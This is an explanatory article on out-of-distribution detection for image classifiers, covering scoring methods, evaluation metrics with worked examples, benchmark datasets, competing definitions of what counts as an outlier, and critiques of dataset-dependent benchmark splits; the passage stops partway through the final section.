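# Semantic Coherence in Out-of-Distribution Detection Benchmarks for Image Classifiers

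## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the categories a machine-learning model learned in training. An image classifier has a fixed list of categories. A classifier that tells ten kinds of animal and vehicle apart has no category for a mushroom, but someone will eventually give it a picture of one. A detector should flag that picture so that a person can look at it or the system can decline to answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave the example of a medical model that confidently labels cases it should pass to a doctor, producing wrong diagnoses that nobody catches.

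Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks with two sets of test images: in-distribution (ID) images, which show classes the classifier knows, and outliers, which show none of them. Researchers do not all define the boundary between the two in the same way. For years, most benchmarks assigned whole datasets to one set or the other, which put images of some known classes among the outliers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed sorting each image by what it shows, whichever dataset it came from. This matters because a detector reduces each image to one number, which can reflect many things about the image besides its class.

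### From an image to a label

A modern image classifier is a neural network, a long chain of numerical operations whose parameters engineers adjust on labelled examples. The last layer but one turns the image into a list of numbers, the penultimate features. There are 512 of them in the network that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, trained on small photographs. The final layer then computes one weighted sum of the features for each class and adds a constant. The result is the class's logit, a raw score that can take any value. With n classes and logits l₁ to lₙ, the softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

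pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / (exp(l₁) + … + exp(lₙ))

The classifier outputs the class with the largest pᵢ.

These probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so softmax cannot return the answer "none of the known classes", as Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) pointed out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. A picture of an unknown object is therefore still assigned to a known class. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, mention a crab that is classified with high confidence as "clapping", although the training set contains nothing related to crabs.

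A classifier sometimes spreads its probability thinly over the classes when given an unknown object. But the exponential in the softmax formula magnifies small differences between logits, so a modest lead for one class becomes near-certainty. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

Softmax also discards information, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits 10, 2 and 1, and another image 3, −5 and −6. Both get a top probability of 0.9995, although the first image produced a much stronger response.

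### A score and a threshold

A detector consists of a scoring function S and a threshold λ. It accepts an image x as ID if S(x) is at least λ and otherwise rejects it as an outlier. Users normally set λ so that the detector accepts a large share of ID images, typically 95%. This requires no outliers, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which outliers will appear.

Below, a higher score means "more in-distribution". Some authors, including Wang and colleagues, use the opposite sign, and multiplying their scores by −1 converts them to this convention. Only the order of the scores matters, so applying any strictly increasing function to them gives the same detector.

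The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

MSP(x) = max(p₁, …, pₙ)

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back to the logits. In its usual form their energy score is

Energy score(x) = log(exp(l₁) + … + exp(lₙ))

which is the negative of a quantity physicists call free energy. It lies close to the largest logit when one logit dominates. In the three-class example above the energy scores are about 10 and 3, so this score separates two images that MSP ties. Liu and colleagues show a real pair with the same pattern. A classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave one of those photographs a softmax score of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99; the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

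The two scores are close relatives. Taking logarithms gives

log MSP(x) = largest logit − energy score(x)

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. Liu and colleagues also argue that ordinary training pushes the energy score up on ID data. Their argument supports at most a tendency, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, and a network could add the same constant to all of an image's logits without changing its loss.

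A third approach leaves the logits aside and asks how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class and a single covariance matrix C, which describes how features scatter around their class means. For an image with features h, the score is

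M(x) = max over classes i of −(h − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. If C were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary squared distance with a minus sign. The matrix C⁻¹ gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training features vary little. The formula fits best if the classes form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds that all have the same shape. Sun and colleagues tested such features for normality and rejected it at the 5% level. This undermines the derivation, though a distance can still be useful when the model behind it is wrong.

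The name "Mahalanobis" also refers to more than one detector. The full method of Lee and colleagues adds a small perturbation to the image and combines scores from several layers of the network. With a threshold that accepted 95% of photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the plain formula rejected 54.5% of house-number images and the full method rejected 96.4%.

Four more methods recur in the literature.

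- ODIN, by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the softmax score, divides the logits by a constant called the temperature (often a large one, such as 1,000), and then takes the MSP.
- The k-nearest-neighbours score of Sun and colleagues, still in use in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), scales feature vectors to unit length and takes minus the distance from the test image to its k-th closest training image.
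- ViM, by Wang and colleagues, measures how much of an image's feature vector falls outside the main directions of variation in the training features, and in effect subtracts a multiple of that amount from the energy score.
- Outlier exposure, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trains the classifier on a large auxiliary set of outliers as well, with the aim of making its probabilities uniform on them.

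Outlier exposure changes the classifier. The other scores are post-hoc, meaning they require a trained network and, in some cases, its training images, but no retraining.

### Measuring a detector

A hypothetical test has 20 in-distribution (ID) images and 5 outliers. The ID images score 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.40. The outliers score 0.89, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.30.

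**FPR@95** is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and lower is better. ID images are the positives, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts as ID. To accept 95% of the 20 ID images, the detector must accept 19, which puts the threshold at 0.60. Two of the five outliers score above that, at 0.89 and 0.70, so FPR@95 is 2/5, or 40%.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from one extreme to the other. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counted as half. With 20 ID images and 5 outliers there are 100 pairs to check:

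| Outlier's score | ID images above it | ID images tied with it | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 16 | 1 | 16.5 |
| 0.55 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| 0.45 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The last column adds up to 84.5, so AUROC is 84.5%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect detector 100%.

A small change in scores can affect FPR@95 much more than AUROC. If the ID image at 0.60 scored 0.50 instead, the threshold would have to drop with it, the outlier at 0.55 would be accepted as ID, and FPR@95 would rise from 40% to 60%. AUROC would fall by only one point, to 83.5%. One image matters far less in real test sets, which contain thousands, but FPR@95 still depends on the lowest-scoring few per cent of the ID images. The two metrics can also rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as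 outliers, replacing MSP with the energy score improved FPR@95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but slightly worsened AUROC, from 91.9% to 91.0%.

Readers also have to check which class a paper treats as positive. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the invented test, the detector must catch all five outliers to reach 95%, which puts the threshold just above 0.89. Ten ID images fall below that threshold, so FPR95 is 50%, compared with 40% under the usual definition. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

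**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPR-In treats ID images as positives, so precision is the share of accepted images that are ID, and recall is the share of ID images accepted. At the threshold of 0.60, the detector accepts 19 ID images and 2 outliers, which gives a precision of 19/21, about 90%, and a recall of 95%. AUPR-Out treats outliers as positives. The same threshold rejects 3 outliers and 1 ID image, so precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Each curve plots precision against recall at every threshold.

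Unlike FPR@95 and AUROC, AUPR depends on the ratio of in-distribution images to outliers. A random detector's AUPR, which serves as the baseline, roughly equals the share of positives in the test, here 80% for AUPR-In and 20% for AUPR-Out. If the test held four copies of each outlier, FPR@95 and AUROC would not change, but precision at the 0.60 threshold would fall from 90% to 70%. An AUPR figure is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported both. In one test, MSP reached an AUPR-In of 89% against a baseline of 33%, and an AUPR-Out of 97% against a baseline of 67%.

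**Correct classification rate at a fixed false positive rate** (CCR@FPR) accounts for whether accepted ID images also get the right label, which the metrics above do not. Dhamija and colleagues define it as the share of all ID images that the classifier labels correctly and that score above a threshold set to let through a chosen share of outliers. In the invented test, any threshold between 0.70 and 0.75 lets through one outlier in five and accepts 16 of the 20 ID images. If the classifier labels 15 of those 16 correctly, CCR at 20% FPR is 15/20, or 75%.

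A high rate is harder to reach when fewer outliers may pass. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with plain softmax scores and images of house numbers as outliers, Dhamija and colleagues measured a rate of 65% when one outlier in ten passed and 19% when one in ten thousand did.

### The image collections

The same ten collections recur, some as the ID set, some as a source of outliers, and several as both. The sizes below for the smaller collections come mainly from Hendrycks et al. and Yang et al. Those for ImageNet-1K come from *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), and those for ImageNet-21K from *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018).

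| Collection | What it shows | Size in images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles in 10 classes, 32×32 pixels | 50,000 training; 10,000 test |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 narrower classes, none of them in CIFAR-10, 32×32 pixels | 50,000 training; 10,000 test |
| SVHN | House numbers in street photographs, classes 0 to 9, 32×32 pixels | 604,388 training; 26,032 test |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 ImageNet classes, 64×64 pixels | 100,000 training; 10,000 test |
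| LSUN | 10 kinds of scene | 10,000 test |
| Places365 | 365 kinds of scene | 1,803,460 training; 36,500 test |
| Textures | 47 visual patterns, such as striped or bubbly | 5,640 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals | 1,281,167 training; 50,000 validation; 100,000 test |
| ImageNet-21K | 21,841 classes, the full ImageNet collection | 14,197,122 |
| iNaturalist | Wild plants and animals | 10,000 in the usual outlier subset |

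A dataset name in a results table sometimes refers to only part of the dataset. The usual iNaturalist outliers cover 110 plant species, according to *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023). The "Places" outliers for ImageNet classifiers are 9,822 images from 50 kinds of scene, and Wang and colleagues' version of Textures has 5,160 images instead of 5,640. The ImageNet-1K test labels are not public, so researchers normally test on the 50,000 validation images.

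ImageNet-1K grew out of a competition that began in 2010, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The organisers changed the class list over the years, and only 639 classes appeared in every edition. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), researchers who say a model was "trained on ImageNet" usually mean the 1,000-class list of 2012.

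Both versions of ImageNet take their class names from WordNet, a machine-readable dictionary of English. WordNet groups words that share a meaning into a synset, short for "synonym set", and links each synset to more general and more specific ones, such as "chair" to "furniture". Each ImageNet class is one synset and often has several names. The class for orangutans lists "orangutan", "orang", "orangutang" and the Latin name *Pongo pygmaeus*. To fill a class, ImageNet's creators searched the web with variations of each name, and people then checked whether each picture fitted the synset's definition.

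The links let researchers group classes automatically. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* labels each ImageNet-1K class with whichever of 55 broad concepts, such as plant, tool or vehicle, are above it in the hierarchy. The 1,000 classes sit at different heights in this hierarchy, some very specific and others fairly general. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that no ImageNet-1K class is an ancestor of another, but an ImageNet-21K class can be an ancestor or a descendant of an ImageNet-1K class.

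### One dataset against the others

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and the method for testing it. Earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead reused public datasets. They trained a classifier on one dataset, then used that dataset's test images as ID images and images from elsewhere as outliers.

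The outliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were random noise and photographs from SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the outliers were random noise, handwritten characters, letters in printed typefaces, and black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs. Against SUN, MSP reached an AUROC of 95% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for CIFAR-100. Its lowest AUROC was 85%, for MNIST against printed letters.

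Liang and colleagues tested ODIN with a larger version of the same design. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and assembled seven outlier sets: Tiny-ImageNet and LSUN, each cropped in one set and shrunk to 32×32 pixels in another; a scene collection called iSUN; and two kinds of noise. They also made FPR at 95% TPR a main metric. With CIFAR-10 as ID and cropped Tiny-ImageNet as outliers, ODIN reduced this rate from MSP's 34.7% to 4.3% on one network architecture and from 38.9% to 23.4% on another.

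Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and the size of its pixel shifts using 1,000 held-out images from each outlier dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune their method on the test outliers, so they said their results were not directly comparable with ODIN's.

Later authors kept the pattern and mostly changed the datasets. Liu and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 against Textures, SVHN, Places365, two versions of LSUN, and iSUN. A 2021 benchmark for ImageNet-1K took its outliers from iNaturalist, Places, SUN and Textures. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which collected 35 methods in one code library, describes it as common practice to treat an entire dataset as ID and use several other datasets, with no ID categories among them, as the outliers.

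## Deciding what counts as an outlier

Anyone who builds a benchmark first has to decide which images a detector should reject. Testing one dataset against another made this look easy, because a house number is clearly an outlier for a classifier of animals and vehicles. The decision is harder for a sketch of a dog, a dog of a breed missing from the training images, or a landscape with a small car in it.

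### Two kinds of shift

Researchers usually sort such cases by what has changed since training. Write P_train(x, y) for the distribution of images x and labels y in training, and P_test(x, y) for the distribution that the classifier meets afterwards. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define two kinds of change:

- **Covariate shift**: P_test(x) ≠ P_train(x), while P_test(y | x) = P_train(y | x). The images look different, but the rule that connects an image to its label is the same.
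- **Semantic shift**: Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅, where Y_train and Y_test are the sets of classes in training and in the test. No test class appeared in training, so P_train(y) = 0 for every y in Y_test.

For a classifier that knows dogs, blurred photographs of dogs are a covariate shift and photographs of mushrooms are a semantic shift.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), defines semantic shift more loosely, as P_test(y) ≠ P_train(y). Taken literally, that would include a test set with the same ten classes but twice as many cats, which a detector should not reject. Yang, Zhou and colleagues add that the outliers' labels must not overlap with the training labels. They also note that when the classes change, the images change too. A detector can therefore catch new classes by reacting to how the images look rather than to their class.

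Both formulas describe whole distributions, but a benchmark has to label individual images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. Images have so many dimensions that even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images, so on a strict reading, only the training images certainly belong to the distribution.

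### The task decides which differences matter

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue that what counts as an outlier depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, because the combination of furniture defines a scene. For a system that recognises objects, the bed is still a bed, and the odd surroundings should not affect its recognition. Ahmed and Courville say that if we want the object recogniser to be less certain about the bed because it is in a kitchen, we are asking for a biased model.

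They conclude that detection is worthwhile only for semantic shift, such as a different kind of object. A model should cope with a different camera or different image compression.

The premise that the task decides what matters is more secure than the conclusion that the camera does not, because the camera may matter for some tasks. Yang and colleagues allow for this in their survey with a second definition of outliers, as samples to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A game-playing program built for one environment should perhaps refuse to act in any other. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about some medical and privacy-sensitive systems, whose owners may want predictions only on data exactly like the training data. For ordinary image classification, though, they agree with Ahmed and Courville that new classes are the main target.

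### Four definitions

**New-class detection** is the most common choice. An image is an outlier if its class is not on the classifier's list, because the classifier has no correct answer for it. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang et al.) also mentions a use outside safety, in systems that keep learning and need to find new categories to collect data on. The definition depends only on the class list, so one outlier set works for every classifier that shares the list. Benchmarks of this kind usually contain no images of known classes in unfamiliar styles, so they don't penalize a detector that rejects all such images.

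**Detection of any shift** treats an image as an outlier if it does not come from the training distribution, whatever its class. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) gives Generalized ODIN, a 2020 successor to ODIN, as an example. Supporters of this approach argue that rejecting shifted images is safer because accuracy tends to fall sharply under covariate shift.

It is hard to decide how much an image can change before it counts as out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-34. Accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. A detector that rejected every image at factor 2 would discard about four correct predictions for each wrong one. Accuracy declines steadily, and no factor clearly marks where the images stop being in-distribution.

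**Full-spectrum evaluation** instead includes images of known classes in a new style and counts them as ID. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that rejecting such images works against the classifier, because machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) follows the same rule and gives the example of a blurry dog, which a classifier should still recognise as a dog.

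In the full-spectrum paper's benchmarks, the detector for a CIFAR-10 classifier must accept artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten categories. The dogs among these include Eskimo dogs, Shetland sheepdogs and African hunting dogs. For a classifier trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the detector must accept colour photographs of house numbers, which also serve as outliers for CIFAR-10.

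A third benchmark concerns COVID-19 diagnosis. The classifier learns from chest X-rays in one Spanish regional image bank, and the detector must accept X-rays from two other sources. This is in tension with the survey, which cites medical imaging as a field where rejecting any shift can be reasonable. Yang, Zhou and Liu wrote both papers. The two positions are compatible only if hospitals have different needs. One hospital may need a tool that works on every scanner, while another may prefer a tool that rejects images from any scanner it has not seen, and a benchmark builder cannot tell from the X-rays which kind a hospital wants.

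In *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023) try to put this choice into the definition. They distinguish the training distribution from an "intended distribution", which covers everything the classifier ought to handle. A classifier of sitting and flying birds might learn only from images of birds on trees and in the sky, while its intended distribution also includes birds sitting on snow or water. Outliers are images that are improbable under the intended distribution, such as a tree with no bird. Kaur and colleagues also count images that are too blurry or dark to label easily. A slightly blurred bird is still ID, so a person has to choose how much blur makes it an outlier.

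Under **failure detection**, what counts as an outlier depends on the classifier. If f(x) is the classifier's answer for image x and y is the correct label, the detector should accept x when f(x) = y and reject it otherwise. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting misclassified images and detecting out-of-distribution images as two related problems. This definition merges them.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that detectors should be judged by whether they catch a classifier's mistakes, since this is what researchers say they want. Papers on OOD detection commonly open with that goal, but then test whether a detector can tell one set of images from another. Such a test rewards a detector for accepting an ID image that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues add that researchers can easily measure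 failures directly, because they already have the labels and the classifier's predictions, so there is little reason to use a substitute.

Averly and Chao show when two of the other definitions would be right. Rejecting every covariate shift would be right if the classifier were always correct on ID images and always wrong on shifted ones, and accepting every shift would be right if it were always correct on both. Neither assumption held in the brightness experiment, where the network misclassified a fifth of the images at factor 2.

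A drawback of failure detection is that the correct decision for an image depends on the classifier, so two research groups with different classifiers no longer have the same test. Jaeger and colleagues describe a more serious version of this problem. Some detection methods retrain the classifier. If retraining makes the classifier worse, it may produce extra mistakes that are easy to detect, which raises the method's AUROC. They propose instead the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted images averaged over all thresholds. This metric penalizes methods that make the classifier worse.

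The definition also groups a misclassified cat with an unknown mushroom, although they may call for different responses. More training on cats might fix the misclassification, but recognising the mushroom needs a new class. Jaeger and colleagues accept part of this point. When testing detection of new classes, they would leave out misclassified ID images, because rewarding a detector for accepting them is perverse and penalising it for doing so would blur what the test measures.

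### Five images, four definitions

CIFAR-10 has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The table shows what a detector for a CIFAR-10 classifier should do with five images under each definition. The first row shows a breed that is absent from the training images, and the last row shows an ordinary CIFAR-10 test photograph.

| Image | New-class detection | Any shift | Full-spectrum | Failure detection |
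|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of an unfamiliar breed | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept if the classifier answers "dog" |
| Sketch of a dog | Accept, though the test usually omits it | Reject | Accept | Accept if the classifier answers "dog" |
| Fox | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Landscape with a small car | Accept if the car counts | Reject | Accept if the car counts | Accept if the car counts and the classifier answers "automobile" |
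| Cat that the classifier calls a dog | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |

New-class detection and full-spectrum evaluation label all five images the same way. Their tests contain different images, so a detector that rejects every sketch loses points only in full-spectrum evaluation.

What counts as an outlier should depend on what happens after an image is rejected. Ahmed and Courville describe an online tool that identifies plants and animals from users' photographs and should send a possible new species to an expert. This tool needs new-class detection, and its test should probably include full-spectrum images because users have many kinds of cameras. If a machine acts on every answer it accepts, mistakes matter most, so failure detection is a better fit.

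### Objects in the background

The definitions give no single answer for the landscape in the table because they assume that each image has one label. Bitterwolf and colleagues adopt the strict rule that an outlier must not contain an object of any ID class, even in the background.

In one of their examples, a stronger classifier did worse on the benchmark because it recognised objects in the background. The photograph mainly shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with some oranges behind it. Flying foxes are not an ImageNet-1K class, but oranges are. The stronger classifier recognised the oranges with enough confidence for the detector to accept the image, which the benchmark counted as an error. A weaker classifier predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the detector rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as a success.

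A user who photographs a bat and gets the confident answer "orange" could object that the answer is a mistake and the image should count as an outlier. The strict rule keeps the photograph out of the outlier set, but it does not require counting it as ID, so a benchmark can leave it out of both sets. The benchmark then does not test detectors on cluttered pictures, which are very common in practice.

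A related problem arises when two class names fit the same image. *ImageNet-OOD*, by Yang and colleagues, gives the example of "scuba diver", an ImageNet-1K class, and "aqualung", an ImageNet-21K class for the breathing apparatus. Nearly all the images in both classes show a diver wearing an aqualung. A detector has only the image, so the difference in meaning between the two names does not help it.

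### How wide is a class?

Even an image with one clear subject can be hard to classify, because class names can be ambiguous. A Sumatran orangutan fits the common names of ImageNet-1K's orangutan class but not the Latin one, which refers only to the Bornean species. Bitterwolf and colleagues do not count it as an outlier, since the training images could well include some. Under their rule, an outlier must fall outside every name of every ID class. The northern elephant seal qualifies because, although it resembles a sea lion, which is an ID class, it lacks external ears and belongs to a different group of animals.

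This rule protects detectors from unfair penalties but also removes some of the closest outliers from the test. Failure detection has the same problem, because if a classifier calls the Sumatran animal an orangutan, someone still has to decide how broad the class is before marking the answer right or wrong.

Hybrids of two known classes raise the same difficulty. Ahmed and Courville consider a liger, the offspring of a lion and a tiger, shown to a classifier trained on both species. They would want the classifier to divide its probability equally between the two, whereas a new-class detector would reject the animal.

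A classifier may also learn a broader class than the name implies. Suppose it is trained on photographs of dogs and vehicles and then receives one of a cat. It could have labeled every training image correctly by separating animals from vehicles, so nothing in training required it to learn that "dog" is narrower than "animal". The cat's label is new, but to a classifier that learned to separate animals from vehicles, the cat is an unfamiliar kind of animal. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift" and exclude such classes from their dataset.

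The same doubt applies to the fox in the table, which is an outlier under all four definitions. The other animals in CIFAR-10 are birds, cats, deer, frogs and horses, so no training label would contradict a classifier that had learned "canine", which includes foxes, instead of "dog". More classes make the boundaries tighter. If wolves and foxes had been separate training classes, "dog" could not have included them.

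### What training lets a classifier notice

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a theory that a classifier becomes sensitive to the differences that separate its training classes and insensitive to others. Under this theory, outliers that differ from the training data only in other ways are undetectable in principle.

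In the simplest version, each image is a list of numbers, and the images of class i form a bell-shaped cloud around a centre μᵢ. All k clouds have the same shape. The semantic difference space S contains every combination of the differences between centres:

S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}

S has at most k − 1 dimensions. The covariate space consists of the directions at right angles to S. For the dog-and-vehicle classifier, S is the line from the dog centre to the vehicle centre. A cat that lands near the dog end of this line looks like a dog, however different it is in other respects.

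All the classes have the same centre along a covariate direction, so an image's position in that direction carries no information about its class. Training normally includes a small penalty on large weights. Long and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, this penalty shrinks a linear classifier's weights in the covariate directions to zero. The classifier then gives the same distribution of outputs for two clouds that differ only in those directions, so no score based on the outputs can separate them.

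They tested this on artificial data with four numbers per example. The four classes had centres (±2, ±2, 2, 2), so only the first two numbers separated the classes. Outliers centred on (2, 2, −2, −2) matched a known class in those two numbers, and MSP detected them at about chance level, with an AUROC of 50.5%. For outliers centred on (0, 2, −2, −2), AUROC rose to 79.5%.

A test with photographs gave a similar result. Long and colleagues used 100 of the dog breeds in ImageNet-1K to train two kinds of classifier. One kind pooled the breeds into a single "dog" class alongside 99 non-dog classes, and the other had a class for each breed. The outliers were 26 other breeds. All 15 detection methods were close to chance with the pooled class, at 50% to 53% AUROC, but reached 59% to 77% with separate breeds. The two kinds of classifier were also trained on different images, so the labels may not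 explain the whole gap. But detection also got worse when Long and colleagues replaced the ImageNet-1K labels with broader categories and kept the same images.

They advise benchmark builders to choose outliers that differ from the ID data mainly within S. By this standard, an unseen dog breed is a fair outlier for an ImageNet-1K classifier, which has learned to tell many breeds apart, but not for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a single class for dogs. The CIFAR-10 judgment agrees with three columns of the table.

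The theory is about what a detector can do, but a benchmark also has to reflect what it should do. If a kennel club needs to know about unfamiliar breeds, those breeds are OOD even if a coarse classifier fails to detect them, and that failure is a reason to train a finer classifier.

"Semantic" also has an unusual meaning here, because S includes anything that differs on average between the training classes, and backgrounds often do. In Kaur and colleagues' bird example, sitting birds appear with trees and flying birds with sky, so S would include leaves and sky as well as the bird's posture. An outlier could then be detected by its background alone.

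It is also hard to know in advance what a real network has learned to ignore. Long and colleagues trained a network to recognise 300 kinds of object in five visual styles, then used the same objects in a sixth style as outliers. The network did not have to learn style, so detection should have been difficult. With quick line drawings as the sixth style, the 15 methods still reached 75% to 94% AUROC. With clip art, the ten methods tested ranged from 37% to 74%. Long and colleagues suggest that the line drawings also differed from the known styles within S. The accuracy figures support this, since the network recognised 61.7% of the clip-art objects but only 14.5% of the drawn ones. Even so, nobody could have predicted this from the class list. The proof for nonlinear models does not help much either, because it assumes that the input features are independent of one another. Long and colleagues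 describe it as a conceptual extension of the linear case.

### A probe for judging benchmarks

Since S is hard to observe directly, Long and colleagues propose a practical test, the OOD Separability Probe. It freezes a trained classifier and computes its features for ID images and a benchmark's outliers. A second, linear classifier then trains on these features to distinguish the two groups, using half of the outliers and an equal number of ImageNet-1K images. Its AUROC is the separability score, and one run takes about ten minutes on a single GPU.

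Long and colleagues read the score in three ways. If both the score and ordinary detectors' results are very high, the benchmark is so easy that it can't distinguish between good methods. If the score is low, the outliers may not differ from the ID images in any way the classifier has learned. If the score is high and ordinary detectors do badly, the classifier has learned a difference that the detectors miss, so the benchmark deserves more research.

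The probe was applied to eight image sets using a standard ResNet-50 ImageNet-1K classifier. The first five are supposed to contain new classes, and the last three contain only known classes, in new photographs or altered styles.

| Image set | What it shows | Best of ten detectors, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | New classes close to known ones | 77.2% | 96.8% |
| NINCO | 64 new classes, from Bitterwolf and colleagues | 85.2% | 93.6% |
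| OpenImage-O | Varied new classes | 93.8% | 97.1% |
| Textures | Visual patterns | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| iNaturalist | Plants | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | Known classes in newly collected photographs | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| ImageNet-C | Known classes with blur, noise and other corruptions | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet-R | Known classes in art and other renditions | 88.5% | 96.4% |

On this evidence, Textures and iNaturalist are of little further use for comparing strong detectors. SSB-hard looks the most promising, because the probe scores almost 20 points higher on it than the best detector does. The probe's scores are also fairly stable. When trained on a tenth of the outliers instead of half, it still scored 95.4% on SSB-hard and 89.9% on NINCO. A different type of network, a vision transformer, gave similar results, with the score on ImageNet-V2 again far below the rest.

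However, the probe measures whether two sets of images differ, while a benchmark for new classes needs them to differ in class. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R contain no new classes, yet both score higher than NINCO, whose images Bitterwolf and colleagues checked one by one. Long and colleagues respond that ImageNet-1K training may have brought unintended factors into the semantic difference space. That may well be true, but it means that a high score does not establish that an outlier set contains new classes, since a set accidentally filled with corrupted pictures of known classes would score 98.7%.

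The comparison with ordinary detectors is also uneven, because the probe learns from labelled examples of the outliers it has to find, while a post-hoc detector normally sees none. Some of the gap between them may come from those examples, and better scoring would not close that part.

Inspecting the images weakens the SSB-hard result further. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 41.6% of a random sample. A detector that ranked images perfectly by whether they show a known class would place the other 58.4% below all the ID images. It could not separate the 41.6% from the ID images, so it would get half of those pairs right by chance. Its AUROC would be 58.4% + 20.8%, or about 79%. The best real detector scores 77.2%, so most of the apparent room for improvement on SSB-hard would come from rejecting images that are not outliers under the strict rule.

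## Sorting images by meaning instead of by dataset

A standard early test for CIFAR-10 classifiers used the CIFAR-10 test images as the in-distribution (ID) set and 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet images as outliers. Both collections contain dogs, so to get a perfect score, a detector had to accept every dog from CIFAR-10 and reject every golden retriever and Chihuahua from Tiny-ImageNet. Ahmed and Courville pointed out in 2019 that the two collections also share cats, frogs and birds. In 2021, Yang and colleagues named this design the dataset-dependent split and built two benchmarks to replace it.

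### What hidden ID images do to the scores

When a detector accepts a Tiny-ImageNet dog, the dataset-dependent benchmark records a false positive, although the image does show a known class. If such hidden ID images make up a share c of the outlier set, then

observed FPR = c × (acceptance rate of hidden ID images) + (1 − c) × (true FPR)

where the true FPR is the share of genuine outliers that the detector accepts.

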